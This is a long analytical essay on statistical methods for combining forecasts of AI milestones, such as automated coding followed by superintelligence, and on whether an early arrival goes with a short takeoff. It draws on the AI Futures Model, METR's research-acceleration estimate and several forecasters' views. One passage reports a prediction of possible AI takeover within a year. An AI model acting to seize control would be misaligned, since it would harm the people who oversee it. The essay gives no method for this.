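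Most likely values don't add reliably either. Book (2004), in *How To Make Your Cost Estimate*, warns that adding up the most likely cost of each part of a project doesn't give the most likely total. For space and other high-technology projects, the sum almost certainly underestimates the actual cost. The same problem can arise when a reader adds a most likely interval to a most likely year, such as the 2027 of AI 2027. In an example from GAO, a single-figure estimate of $825,000 has only about a 40% chance of covering the final cost, and the simulated median is $908,000.

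### Where the extra spread falls

In the nine-cell table, replacing the fixed 3-year interval with the full set of intervals moves a third of the futures 2 years earlier, leaves a third unchanged, and moves a third 7 years later. Most of the added spread is therefore on the late side.

This is typical of a right-skewed interval. Compared with a forecast that adds the median interval to every date, the full conversion can move a future earlier by at most the median interval, because D can't be negative. There is no such limit on how much later it can move a future.

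The exponential distribution allows an exact check with continuous dates. It describes a wait in which the chance of arrival in the next month, if the milestone hasn't arrived yet, is always the same. If T and D are independent exponentials with the same mean m, *Sums of Independent Random Variables* gives the density of their sum as (s/m²)e^(−s/m). With a mean of 5 years each, both have an SD of 5 years and a median of about 3.5, and the percentiles in years are:

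| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival date alone | 0.5 | 3.5 | 11.5 |
| Arrival date plus the median interval | 4.0 | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Arrival date plus the full interval | 2.7 | 8.4 | 19.4 |

Using the full interval instead of the fixed shift makes the 10th percentile 1.3 years earlier, the median about 1.5 years later, and the 90th percentile 4.5 years later. The 80% range is 53% wider than the arrival date's, but the SD is only 41% larger, so applying the square-root rule to percentile ranges of skewed forecasts gives the wrong answer.

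The early side can still matter a lot to someone preparing for superintelligence. In this example, the fixed shift gives no chance that the later milestone arrives within 3 years, while the full distribution gives 12%. The chance that it takes more than 20 years also rises, from under 4% to about 9%.

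## Whether early arrival goes with a short interval

In the AI Futures Model, early coding automation goes with a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo doubts this link, and whether he is right depends on how AI research works.

### A cause that shortens both periods

AI systems already help people build better AI systems. How much they help is uncertain, and it affects both the time before coding automation and the time after it.

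Suppose human researchers without AI would need 6 more years to reach the automated coder (AC) and another 12 to get from there to superintelligence (ASI). The speed-ups in this table are invented:

| | Speed-up before AC | Arrival of AC | Speed-up after AC | Interval from AC to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps a little | 1.2 times | in 5 years | 4 times | 3 years |
| AI helps a lot | 2 times | in 3 years | 12 times | 1 year |

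Here the early arrival of AC is a sign that AI helps a lot, and it is this help, not the early arrival itself, that makes the interval short. A forecaster who could measure the help directly would learn nothing more about the interval from the date of AC.

METR's study of the AI company Anthropic is the closest anyone has come to such a measurement. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance.

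The same finding has shortened forecasts for both periods. Lifland and colleagues brought forward their forecast for the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Lifland and colleagues also use a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which puts superintelligence about a year away if there is a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps improving its own software faster and faster without needing more computing power. If the difficulty of finding improvements instead grows faster than AI's ability to find them, a strong early speed-up could still lead into a long takeoff.

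Coding ability and research taste may also improve together. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research, a new organisation, in which the AI model Opus 5 matched expert humans on checkable tests of research taste. Halstead took this as evidence that human-level coding was closer too. If both skills come from the same general progress, then when AC arrives early, AI is also quickly gaining the research taste it still lacks.

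The link may be weaker for judgments that are hard to check. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, describes a variant of the AI Futures Model that models one part of research taste separately, the ability to tell whether a good test result reflects real value. If this ability improves by half a standard deviation for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, AI that matches top experts at virtually everything (TED-AI) arrives in February 2029. If it improves by 3 standard deviations, the AI Futures Model's rate for research taste in general, TED-AI arrives in June 2027. Coding is much easier to check, so AI could master it early in either case, and an early AC would then be only weak evidence of a short interval.

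### Slower growth in late worlds

AI progress also depends on how fast companies add computing power and staff. In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says he expects both to grow much more slowly in the 2030s and beyond if AI that matches top experts hasn't arrived by then. Companies can't multiply their spending every year indefinitely. Slower growth delays a milestone that hasn't arrived yet, and it also means that companies are adding hardware more slowly when takeoff begins.

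This matters most if software improvements alone aren't enough to reach ASI. In some runs of the AI Futures Model, the intelligence explosion stalls, and reaching ASI takes more computing power. If it takes 100 times as much, the wait is 3.3 years when computing power grows fourfold a year, but more than 11 years when it grows 50% a year.

Unlike in the earlier example, the arrival date itself affects the interval here. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how much AI helps with research would have reason to expect a longer takeoff after a late arrival.

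Slower growth also makes late arrivals harder to forecast. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would narrow its forecast for AC, the project replied that it should on average, but that evidence for longer timelines could make the forecasters less confident. This is partly because they project slower growth in computing power and staff in later years, which spreads the possible dates over a longer period.

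Lifland and Kokotajlo introduced a simpler positive dependence by stretching the whole AI 2027 scenario, including takeoff, to match the slower pace of progress. They also expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, which would cause further delay.

### The link in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model simulates arrival dates and intervals together. Each run starts with one set of values for the uncertain parameters, such as how fast research taste improves and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments holds back research. The run then continues through AC and SAR to ASI using the same formulas, so its arrival date and interval both come from the same parameter values. Running the model thousands of times with different values shows how the date and the interval are related under the model's assumptions.

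The AI Futures Project examined the relation through a ratio it calls *b*, which is the time AI takes to double the speed of research divided by the time the previous doubling took. It is calculated for a case where AI has taken over all AI research and only its research taste improves, with no extra computing power or better coding. Each doubling takes less time than the last if *b* is below 1, and more if it is above 1.

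Two quantities determine *b*, which Lifland explains in the AXRP interview. One, m, measures how much better taste adds to research. Each tenfold gain in software efficiency increases research effort by m factors of ten. The other, β (beta), measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each tenfold gain in software efficiency requires the total stock of research to grow by β factors of ten. Together they give

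b = 2^(β/m − 1)

With the model's median values of β = 0.315 and m = 0.248, *b* is about 1.2, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. In the AI 2027 takeoff model, *b* was about 0.7. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 17 months when *b* is 0.7 and about 45 months when it is 1.2.

With Lifland's parameter estimates, 17% of all runs have a feedback loop at least as strong as AI 2027's median, compared with 35% of the runs that reach the superhuman coder (SC) in 2027. A run with feedback this strong is therefore about 2.6 times as likely to reach SC in 2027 as a run with weaker feedback.

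This is clear positive dependence, but nearly two-thirds of the runs that reach SC in 2027 don't have the strong feedback. The figures also describe *b*, not the length of takeoff. Only 17% of all runs match AI 2027's feedback, but 38% have a takeoff as fast as its median, mainly because the newer model lets computing power grow. Finally, the figures compare runs that reach SC in 2027 with all runs, so they don't show how takeoff in 2035 differs from takeoff in 2050.

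The AI Futures Project gives two reasons for the link. Some parameters make automation more powerful both before and after SC, as in the earlier example. The forecasters also set the model to draw correlated values for how quickly coding ability and research taste improve, so that fast progress in one would tend to come with fast progress in the other.

The result is therefore partly an assumption. The forecasters may well be right that the two skills improve together, but the simulation can't be evidence for that, because they built that assumption into it. Rerunning the model with those correlations set to zero would show how much of the link comes from its other assumptions.

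Those other assumptions are guesses too. Between AI 2027 and December 2025, the project changed its account of how much AI speeds up research before SC, and this alone moved SC about two years later. If AI speeds up research less before SC, the shared cause has less effect on the arrival date, which should weaken the dependence. METR's estimate points toward stronger dependence, because it implies that by late 2026 AI was speeding up research far more than the forecasters had expected from the model.

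The November update shows how the built-in link affects a forecast. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date for SAR in those runs was February 2027, partly because AI had usually reached a median researcher's taste by September 2026. The dates moved later when the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than was typical in the first set of runs.

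Filtering runs like this is a sensible way to use new evidence, and a reader who treated T and D as independent would miss its effect on the interval. But it can only reflect links already in the model. It also relies on runs the forecasters had considered very unlikely, and they say they don't yet know why the model was wrong.

### Hardware overhang

Kokotajlo gave two reasons why a late start might lead to a very fast takeoff. A vast amount of computing power would have accumulated by then, and the methods that first reached the milestone might use it very inefficiently.

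The reasons reinforce each other. Suppose the first AC needs an enormous data center because its methods are crude, and researchers, by then including the AI itself, find a way to get the same performance from a hundredth of the computing power. The company can then run 100 times as many copies on the same machines, or use the spare capacity to train a much better AI. If the milestone were reached early, with less hardware and more efficient methods, there would be less room for such a jump.

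This is a version of an older argument about "hardware overhang". Some early AI forecasts assumed that human-level AI would arrive once computers could match the brain's processing power. According to the AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, and later moved the date to 2040. In 2010, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg considered what would happen if the hardware were ready before the software. Nick Bostrom discussed the same possibility in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

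When unfinished software delays the first milestone, each year of delay adds to the computing power available when the software finally works. If the stock of computing power doubles every year and the program needs a fixed amount, a ten-year delay allows about 1,000 times as many copies on the first day. Late arrival then goes with a short interval, so the dependence between arrival date and interval is negative.

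Whether the overhang argument applies depends on why the milestone was late. If AI companies spent ten extra years looking for a missing idea, they would have far more hardware than the idea needed. If AC was late because it needed much more computing power than people expected, the first AC would use most of the hardware that had accumulated. A forecaster who thinks hardware is the main constraint should therefore give the argument little weight.

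AI companies also use their hardware to train the largest systems they can, rather than leaving it idle until software improves. So the modern version of the argument depends less on unused hardware than on how inefficient the first successful methods are. In most runs of the AI Futures Model, most of the progress toward human-level AI comes from software, which makes it at least plausible that missing ideas could cause a delay.

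Even a huge stock of computing power wouldn't help with steps that have to happen one after another. Kokotajlo wanted to think more about such limits, since the December model assumed that computing power for experiments would be the bottleneck. The August 2026 version accounts for companies having to train a model before they can benefit from better software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead gives a 25% chance that unknown bottlenecks of this kind prevent takeoff to TED-AI in under six months. The more such limits matter, the less a late start can shorten takeoff.

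The overhang argument is about how much computing power exists, and the slower-growth argument is about how fast it increases, so both could be right if arrival is late. If AI can improve quickly through software alone, the large stock of computing power makes takeoff very fast. If it can't, progress has to wait for new hardware, which by then arrives slowly. Late arrival might therefore make both very short and very long intervals more likely without changing the typical interval much. T and D would then be almost uncorrelated but not independent.

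### Where the first milestone falls

Negative dependence can also come from how the first milestone is defined. A stricter milestone, such as SC rather than AC, takes longer to reach and leaves less to do before the second milestone. If forecasts define "coding automation" differently, later dates may therefore come with shorter intervals, even when the forecasters agree about how AI will progress.

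A single definition can produce the same effect, because AI systems that meet it may differ in their other skills. In the AI 2027 takeoff estimate, Kokotajlo and Lifland split the time from an AI as good as a median researcher to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) into two parts, before and after the first superhuman coder (SC). They point out that the two parts are "anti-correlated", because an SC with better research taste takes longer to arrive but has less left to learn to become a SAR.

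Suppose it takes five years to reach SAR. If the first SC has modest research taste, it might arrive after one year, leaving four years until SAR. If it has excellent taste, it might arrive after three years, leaving two. In the extreme case, the first SC is already a SAR, so SC arrives after five years and the interval is zero.

This kind of uncertainty affects when SC arrives but not when SAR arrives. If SC arrives two years later, the interval from SC to SAR is two years shorter. A reader who treats T and D as independent would count this uncertainty twice and get too wide a range of dates for SAR.

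Davidson's earlier and more detailed Full Takeoff Model has a similar trade-off. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* introduces the approach, in which AI gets steadily more capable with more training compute and better algorithms. The model measures takeoff from the point where AI can automate 20% of tasks to the point where it can automate all of them. Suppose a forecaster is sure how much compute full automation requires, but not how much less is enough for 20%. The wider the gap between the two requirements, the earlier AI reaches 20% and the longer takeoff lasts.

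A wide gap also brings full automation forward, because partly capable AI has more years to help with the research. People who expect a gradual takeoff because they expect a wide gap should therefore expect it to end sooner than people who expect a sudden takeoff.

So forecasters need to know why they are uncertain about the first milestone. Uncertainty about the general pace of AI progress tends to produce positive dependence, while uncertainty about the order in which AI will master different skills tends to produce negative dependence. Most forecasts of AC contain both, and the larger one determines the sign. The order of skills could easily matter more for a short step such as SC to SAR, but it should matter less over the longer interval from AC to ASI.

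### Patterns across forecasters

Dependence in a conversion is about one person's beliefs, so comparing Lifland's estimates with Kokotajlo's shows only how they differ, not whether the dependence is positive or negative.

The pattern across forecasters can even have the opposite sign. In this invented example, each forecaster thinks two futures are equally likely:

| | Arrival date (T) | Interval (D) |
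|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A, early future | 1 year | 4 years |
| Forecaster A, late future | 3 years | 6 years |
| Forecaster B, early future | 5 years | 1 year |
| Forecaster B, late future | 7 years | 3 years |

Both forecasters think arrival and interval are positively dependent, meaning that a later arrival goes with a longer interval. But A expects an earlier arrival and a longer interval than B does, so pooling all four futures gives a correlation of about −0.5.

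Among the AI Futures Project's forecasters, those who expect AC sooner also expect research taste to improve faster afterwards, which shortens the takeoff. Kokotajlo expects AC sooner than Lifland, and his median for how fast taste improves was 3.0, compared with Lifland's 2.1. Changing only that parameter in the model gives a takeoff of 1 year with Kokotajlo's value and 1.75 years with Lifland's. In August, Lifland raised his figure to 2.3, and Halstead, whose median date for AC lay between the other two, chose 2.69.

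Three colleagues who share a model and discuss the same evidence don't provide much independent support for a pattern. Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagree about the two periods for partly different reasons. For AC, a major reason is that they differ on how long a coding task an AI must complete with 80% reliability before it can replace a company's programmers. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median was a task that would take a person 3 years, which he later cut to 1 year, while Lifland's was about 125 years. This disagreement about what AC requires has no obvious connection to how quickly research taste improves afterwards.

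In a comment on the April 2026 update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher who publishes forecasts, gave a somewhat earlier date for AC than Lifland but a later one for TED-AI, which implies a longer interval between them. Greenblatt had first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland but changed this after looking more closely at his numbers, and he said his views weren't very stable.

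The negative pattern may be common outside this small group. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI combine very short timelines to artificial general intelligence (AGI) with a very slow takeoff. Definitions may explain part of this, since Cotra calls both AGI and superintelligence slippery terms. People who call a weaker system AGI will expect it sooner and see more left to do afterwards.

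None of these comparisons shows what any of the forecasters would conclude from an early arrival. But Lifland's figures in the AXRP interview show that his beliefs are well short of perfect positive dependence, in which an earlier arrival always means a shorter interval. He gave rough medians of 2032 for AC and 2035 for TED-AI, but a median of only about 1.25 years for the time between them. With perfect positive dependence, the median arrival date would go with the median interval, and his median for TED-AI would be early 2033. These figures can't show whether he thinks arrival date and interval are weakly positively dependent, independent or negatively dependent.

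A reader who can't decide which forecaster to believe should keep each forecaster's arrival date paired with that forecaster's interval. Combining an early arrival from Kokotajlo with a long interval from Greenblatt might produce a forecast that neither of them believes. If the pairs are kept intact, any tendency for early arrivals to go with short intervals across forecasters becomes part of the reader's own uncertainty.

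Halstead's August forecast shows how to change the distribution of arrival dates while keeping each date paired with its takeoff. His own dates for AC were more spread out than the model's, so he reweighted the simulated runs until the dates matched his view. Each run kept its own takeoff, and he then applied his limits on takeoff length. This method preserves most of the model's dependence between arrival date and takeoff length, whether or not that dependence is correct.

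### Evidence about the sign

No interval has been completed yet. When one is, it will provide only one arrival date and one interval length, and a correlation can't be calculated from a single pair.

Forecasters can still look for evidence about the causes, for example by testing whether AI systems that get better at coding also get better at research taste. Lifland told AXRP that essentially nobody had publicly studied how quickly taste improves as AI becomes more capable in general. P-Zero's work is a start. If the two skills rise together from one model to the next, some data will support the correlation that the AI Futures Project put in by hand. If coding keeps improving much faster than taste, early AC will be a poor guide to the rest of takeoff.

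The AI Futures Project already uses historical data on how quickly AI has moved through the range of human ability on various measures. For each skill, we could compare the date when AI matched a typical person (the arrival) with the time it then took to match the best (the interval). If AI crossed the human range faster for the skills it reached later, that would support the overhang argument. But people did nearly all the research behind those advances, so the data can't test the strongest argument for positive dependence, which is that AI speeds up its own development.

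If AC arrives later than expected, the reason for the delay will help predict the length of the takeoff. Negative dependence, where a later arrival goes with a shorter takeoff, becomes more plausible if the delay ends with a new idea that needs only a small part of the available hardware, or if the cost of running the first AC falls steeply within months. A long takeoff is more likely if progress has simply slowed along with the growth of computing power.

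If AC comes soon, METR's kind of measurement will be more useful. The positive case predicts that AI's contribution to research will keep growing as AI does more of the work. If the speed-up rises from 1.7-fold to 3-fold or more as AC approaches, that would support a short interval. If it levels off, that would suggest that other bottlenecks are now limiting progress.

A revised forecast like Paul Christiano's is weak evidence about the sign of the dependence. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote one of the best-known arguments for slow takeoff. According to Mowshowitz, he predicted in November 2026 that progress would be very rapid very soon, with a possible takeover by AI within 6 to 12 months. He may now expect both an earlier arrival and a shorter interval, as positive dependence would predict. But he was responding to new evidence about AI research, which could have changed his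 view of takeoff whatever he believed about the date.

For arrival in the next few years, positive dependence is better supported, because METR has found signs of the shared cause that would produce it. For arrival in the 2040s, nobody has comparable evidence, and slower growth and hardware overhang would have opposite effects on the interval. The sign of the dependence may differ between early and late dates, and a single correlation for the whole forecast would hide any difference.

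## Calculating with dependence, and with ignorance about it

Convolution applies the same distribution of intervals to every arrival date. A forecaster who expects early coding automation to come with a fast takeoff can't use it, and has to specify which intervals tend to go with which dates. Forecasters can calculate an answer whether they can describe this dependence in detail or don't even know if it is positive or negative, but the answers look very different in the two cases.

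### The covariance term

Under independence, the variances of T and D simply add. Under dependence, the average product of their distances from their means may not be zero. Statisticians call this average the covariance, and dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation, written ρ (rho). The variance of the converted date is then

Var(S) = Var(T) + Var(D) + 2ρ SD(T) SD(D)

In their guide for risk analysts, *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) check the formula on two normal quantities with standard deviations of 2 and 1. If the quantities were independent, their sum would have a variance of 5. A correlation of 0.5 raises the variance to 7, and a simulation with 1,000 draws gave 7.12.

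If the arrival date has a standard deviation of 5 years and the interval has a standard deviation of 3 years, the formula gives the figures below. The last two columns also assume that T and D are jointly normal.

| Correlation | SD of the converted date (years) | Width of the 80% range (years) | Chance that S falls over 10 years after its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.00 | 17.9 | 7.7% |
| 0 | 5.83 | 14.9 | 4.3% |
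| −0.5 | 4.36 | 11.2 | 1.1% |

The mean of S is the same in every row. But a forecaster who can't choose between 0.5 and −0.5 is unsure by a factor of seven about the chance of a very late date.

In the bottom row, the converted date has a smaller standard deviation than the arrival date's 5 years, so the forecaster can date the later milestone more precisely than the first. This happens when the terms that the interval adds to the variance sum to less than zero:

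SD(D)² + 2ρ SD(T) SD(D) < 0

Dividing by 2 SD(T) SD(D) turns this into

ρ < −SD(D) / (2 SD(T))

With standard deviations of 5 and 3, the correlation between T and D has to be below −0.3 for S to have a standard deviation under 5. The extreme case is the earlier example, in which the superhuman AI researcher always arrives in five years and only the date of the superhuman coder varies. T and D then have equal standard deviations and a correlation of −1, so S has no spread.

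The condition gets harder to meet as the interval becomes more uncertain, and no correlation can meet it once the interval's standard deviation, SD(D), is at least twice the arrival date's, SD(T). If we fit one lognormal to Kokotajlo's August dates for the automated coder (AC) and another to Lifland's chances of getting from AC to superintelligence (ASI), the interval's standard deviation is nearly eight times the arrival date's. The date of ASI then has a larger standard deviation than the date of AC, however the interval depends on the date of AC.

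### The same six numbers, paired differently

In the nine-future example, the first milestone arrives in 2, 5 or 12 years and the later one follows after another 1, 3 or 10 years, with each value equally likely. If the shortest interval always goes with the earliest arrival and the longest with the latest, only three futures remain, and the later milestone arrives in 3, 8 or 22 years. If instead the longest interval goes with the earliest arrival and the shortest with the latest, the later milestone arrives in 12, 8 or 13 years.

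| | Same order | Independent | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (years) | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Standard deviation (years) | 8.04 | 5.70 | 2.16 |
| Median (years) | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Chance of arrival within 3 years | 1/3 | 1/9 | 0 |
| Chance of arrival within 12 years | 2/3 | 5/9 | 2/3 |
| Chance of arrival after more than 15 years | 1/3 | 1/9 | 0 |

The same-order column shows perfect positive dependence. Assuming independence in that case would put the chance of superintelligence within 3 years at a third of its true value, and would understate the chance of waiting more than 15 years by the same factor. Assuming independence understates the chances of very early and very late outcomes when dependence is positive, and overstates them when it is negative.

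The medians add in the same-order column (5 + 3 = 8), though they didn't under independence. The future with the median T now also has the median D, and the same holds at every other percentile. Someone who converts a forecast by adding the two 10th percentiles, the two medians and the two 90th percentiles has therefore assumed perfect positive dependence, probably without meaning to.

Few forecasters believe in either perfect ordering. There are four practical ways to put something in between into the calculation.

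### A separate interval for each bracket of arrival dates

The most direct way is to ask the forecaster for several conditional intervals. How long would takeoff last if AC arrived before 2029? What if it arrived between 2029 and 2034, or later? The law of total probability then combines the answers:

P(S ≤ s) = Σ P(T in bracket i) × P(S ≤ s | T in bracket i)

The vertical bar means "given that", and the sum runs over all the brackets. In a simulation, the reader draws an arrival date, looks up its bracket and draws the interval from that bracket's distribution.

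Here is a milder positive dependence in the running example. Each row gives the chances of the three intervals for one arrival date.

| Arrival date | D = 1 | D = 3 | D = 10 | Chance that S is within 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| T = 5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| T = 12 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |

Each arrival date has a probability of 1/3, so the chance of reaching the later milestone within 8 years is (5/6 + 2/3 + 0) / 3 = 1/2, compared with 4/9 under independence. The chance of reaching it within 3 years rises from 1/9 to 1/6.

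The three interval columns each average 1/3, which matches the original forecast for D. The same check is useful for a real forecaster's answers. If their conditional intervals, weighted by the chance of each bracket, don't reproduce their unconditional interval, at least one of the answers has to change.

Brackets suit AI milestones well because the dependence may change sign between early and late dates, and each bracket can have its own answer. The forecaster also answers a question about a concrete situation instead of estimating a correlation coefficient. The weakness is that T and D remain independent inside each bracket. If one bracket covers 2035 to 2050, arrivals in 2036 and 2049 get the same interval. Ferson and colleagues also warn that the number of judgments multiplies as more uncertain quantities are added, but three or four brackets are manageable for one arrival date and one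 interval.

### Fast worlds and slow worlds

Many arguments about dependence contrast kinds of world, such as one where AI helps a lot with its own development and one where it helps a little. A forecaster can give each kind a probability, forecast T and D for each, and assume the two are independent only within a kind. Ferson and colleagues call this stratification and give the example of components from two factories, which an analyst might treat as separate groups.

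The dependence then comes from the difference between the worlds. If the fast world has probability p, the covariance is

p(1 − p) × (difference in mean arrival date) × (difference in mean interval)

Suppose the fast world has a 40% chance, a mean arrival of 3 years and a mean interval of 1 year, and the slow world has means of 9 years and 6 years. The covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × 6 × 5 = 7.2. If the overall standard deviations are 5 and 3 years, the correlation is 7.2 / 15 = 0.48. So two fairly ordinary scenarios can produce a correlation close to the 0.5 in the first table.

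The main advantage of this method is that new evidence updates the arrival date and the length of takeoff together, so forecasters don't have to decide separately how much to shorten takeoff. If a measurement like METR's raises the chance of the fast world from 40% to 70%, the mean arrival date moves from 6.6 to 4.8 years away and mean takeoff shrinks from 4 to 2.5 years. The mean converted date therefore moves from 10.6 to 7.3 years away.

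Two worlds may be too few. A forecaster who thinks hardware overhang is plausible needs a third, with a late arrival and a very short interval, which lowers the correlation. The assumption of independence within each world is also questionable, because "AI helps a lot" covers everything from a doubling of research speed to a hundredfold increase.

### An imposed rank correlation

When a reader has two finished forecasts, wants to leave both unchanged, and has only a rough idea of how strongly they are related, the usual solution is to impose a rank correlation. This is the correlation between the ranks of the arrivals, so it depends on whether an arrival is the 50th or the 900th earliest of 1,000, not on how many years separate two arrivals.

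The standard method comes from *A distribution-free approach to inducing rank correlation among input variables* (Iman and Conover, 1982). The reader draws a list of arrival dates and a list of intervals as if they were independent, then builds a scratch table of random numbers with the desired correlation, using one column for each list. The reader reorders each list so that its ranks match those in its column, and adds each date to the interval now paired with it. Reordering changes only the pairing, so each list keeps its original values.

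Iman and Conover developed the method for a model of buried nuclear waste, in which the time until groundwater reaches the waste depends on the properties of the surrounding rock. In *Risk Methodology for Geologic Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (1980), they applied it to 15 variables with 100 values each. The largest error among the 105 pairwise correlations was about 0.036.

A copula does the same job with a formula. It is a function that joins two separate distributions into a joint one, and it contains everything about the dependence and nothing about the two distributions themselves. The normal copula borrows its dependence from a pair of correlated normal quantities. For two lognormal forecasts, the simulation from earlier needs only one extra line:

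1. Draw z₁ and z₂ independently from a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Calculate w = r z₁ + √(1 − r²) z₂.
3. Set T to its median times e^(σ_T z₁) and D to its median times e^(σ_D w).

The formula in Ferson and colleagues converts a rank correlation ρ_s to r = 2 sin(πρ_s / 6), with the angle in radians. A rank correlation of 0.5 gives an r of 0.52, so the difference hardly matters.

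It matters much more to avoid using an ordinary correlation in years. As *An invitation to coupling and copulas* (2015) explains, two given distributions may not allow every correlation from −1 to 1. For the lognormals fitted to Kokotajlo's dates and Lifland's interval, perfect positive dependence gives an ordinary correlation of 0.90, and perfect negative dependence gives only −0.27. A correlation of −0.5 is therefore impossible, and a reader who saw −0.27 might mistake the strongest possible negative dependence for a weak one. Rank correlations avoid this problem because they can take any value from −1 to 1 for continuous distributions.

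### What one correlation leaves open

The method produces one forecast from one number, but other forecasts are consistent with the same number. *An invitation to coupling and copulas* describes a way to get any attainable correlation by mixing the two perfect orderings. In the running example, suppose there is a 46% chance that the intervals go in the same order as the arrival dates and a 54% chance that they go in reverse. The correlation is then zero to within rounding, so the mean and standard deviation are 11 and 5.70 years, as they are under independence. But the chance of reaching the later milestone within 12 years is 2/3 instead of 5/9, and the chance within 3 years is 15% instead of 11%.

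Ferson and colleagues show how large the effect can be by adding two uncorrelated quantities, each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 25. Among ten patterns of dependence that they drew, the smallest possible sum ranged from 2 to 14. Their bounds over all uncorrelated patterns allowed up to a 40% chance of a sum below 14. In the tails, knowing that the correlation was zero did not narrow the bounds at all, and knowing that it was 0.5 barely narrowed them.

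AI forecasts need the most care in the tails. Someone planning for an early emergency wants to know how often one of the earliest arrivals comes with one of the shortest takeoffs. If arrival date and takeoff length have a rank correlation of 0.5, a normal copula gives about a 1.3% chance that arrival is among the earliest 5% and takeoff is among the shortest 5%. An even mixture of perfect positive dependence and independence has the same rank correlation but gives 2.6%. Independence alone gives 0.25%.

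The normal copula has no tail dependence, meaning that the link between T and D fades as the outcomes become more extreme. If T and D are positively dependent because AI might accelerate its own development, the link should probably get stronger in the earliest futures. A normal copula would then understate the chance of a very early ASI, even with the right correlation. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026) also uses a normal copula, to join separate economic forecasts, and calls the result "at best a second-best solution" because a joint forecast would not need the extra assumption.

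### A joint simulation

The remaining approach, which Ferson and colleagues call functional modeling, is to model the causes and let the dependence follow from them. The analyst rewrites the problem in terms of inputs that really are independent, then calculates both T and D from them. The AI Futures Model largely works this way.

A very small version is enough to show what a shared cause can do. Suppose an unknown pace factor g stretches or shrinks both periods:

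T = g × T₀ and D = g × D₀

If g, T₀ and D₀ are independent lognormals, the correlation between the logarithms of T and D, which is also the r in the copula recipe, is σ_g² / (σ_T σ_D). For Kokotajlo's arrival dates σ_T is about 0.85, and for Lifland's interval σ_D is about 1.41. If the pace is uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction (σ_g = 0.6), r is 0.30. Even if the pace accounted for all the uncertainty about arrival, r would reach only 0.60, because much of the uncertainty about the interval would have other causes. A shared pace of this kind therefore doesn't justify an r of 0.8 on its own. A cause that affects takeoff more strongly than arrival, as AI's help with research may, could justify a higher figure.

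Joint simulation is the method most likely to get the tails right, because it doesn't need a copula chosen for convenience. It can also produce dependence that changes sign, if early and late arrivals have different causes. Readers can debate the mechanism, which is easier than debating whether the correlation r should be 0.3 or 0.4.

Removing correlations requires more modeling. Ferson and colleagues describe a hypothetical analyst estimating the risk that an exploding rocket booster at Cape Canaveral sets fire to the Everglades. To remove every correlation, the analyst would need to model how the booster breaks into fragments and how wind and humidity vary together in south Florida. At some point it is more sensible to put in a correlation by hand. The AI Futures Project did this for coding ability and research taste, so that part of its joint simulation has the weaknesses of an imposed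 correlation.

Simulated runs are the best option for a reader who has access to them. Otherwise, brackets are usually better than a correlation, because a forecaster can answer questions about them and they involve fewer hidden assumptions about the tails.

### Bounds when the dependence is unknown

All four methods require some opinion about the dependence. A reader without one can still calculate the lowest and highest chance of meeting a deadline across all possible forms of dependence.

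Andrey Kolmogorov asked what these limits are for a sum of two uncertain quantities. Makarov (1981) found them in *Inequalities for a distribution function of a sum of two random variables*. Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, credit Ludger Rüschendorf with an independent solution in 1982. Frank, Nelsen and Schweizer (1987), in *Best-possible bounds for the distribution of a sum*, gave a shorter derivation using copulas and showed that the limits can't be tightened without some information about the dependence.

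Write F_T(t) for the chance that the first milestone arrives within t years and F_D(d) for the chance that the interval lasts d years or less. For a deadline s, try every way of splitting it into t + d = s. Then

P(S ≤ s) is at least the largest value of F_T(t) + F_D(d) − 1, or zero if that is negative

P(S ≤ s) is at most the smallest value of F_T(t) + F_D(d), or one if that is larger

The running example shows why. A deadline of 12 years can be split into 5 years for arrival and 7 for the interval. Arrival happens within 5 years in 2/3 of futures, and the interval is 7 years or less in 2/3. Both must therefore be true in at least 1/3 of futures, all of which meet the deadline, so the chance of meeting it is at least 1/3. The upper limit comes from splitting the deadline into 11.5 and 0.5. A future can meet the deadline only if arrival takes no more than 11.5 years or the interval no more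 than half a year. The first happens in 2/3 of futures and the second never does, so the chance can't exceed 2/3.

The chance of reaching the later milestone within 12 years therefore lies between 1/3 and 2/3. The milestone comes too late if T is 12, which has a probability of 1/3, or if T is 5 and D is 10. If the second case never occurs, the chance of meeting the deadline is 2/3. If an arrival in year 5 is always followed by a 10-year interval, the chance is 1/3. Under independence, the second case has a probability of 1/9, which gives the 5/9 in the table.

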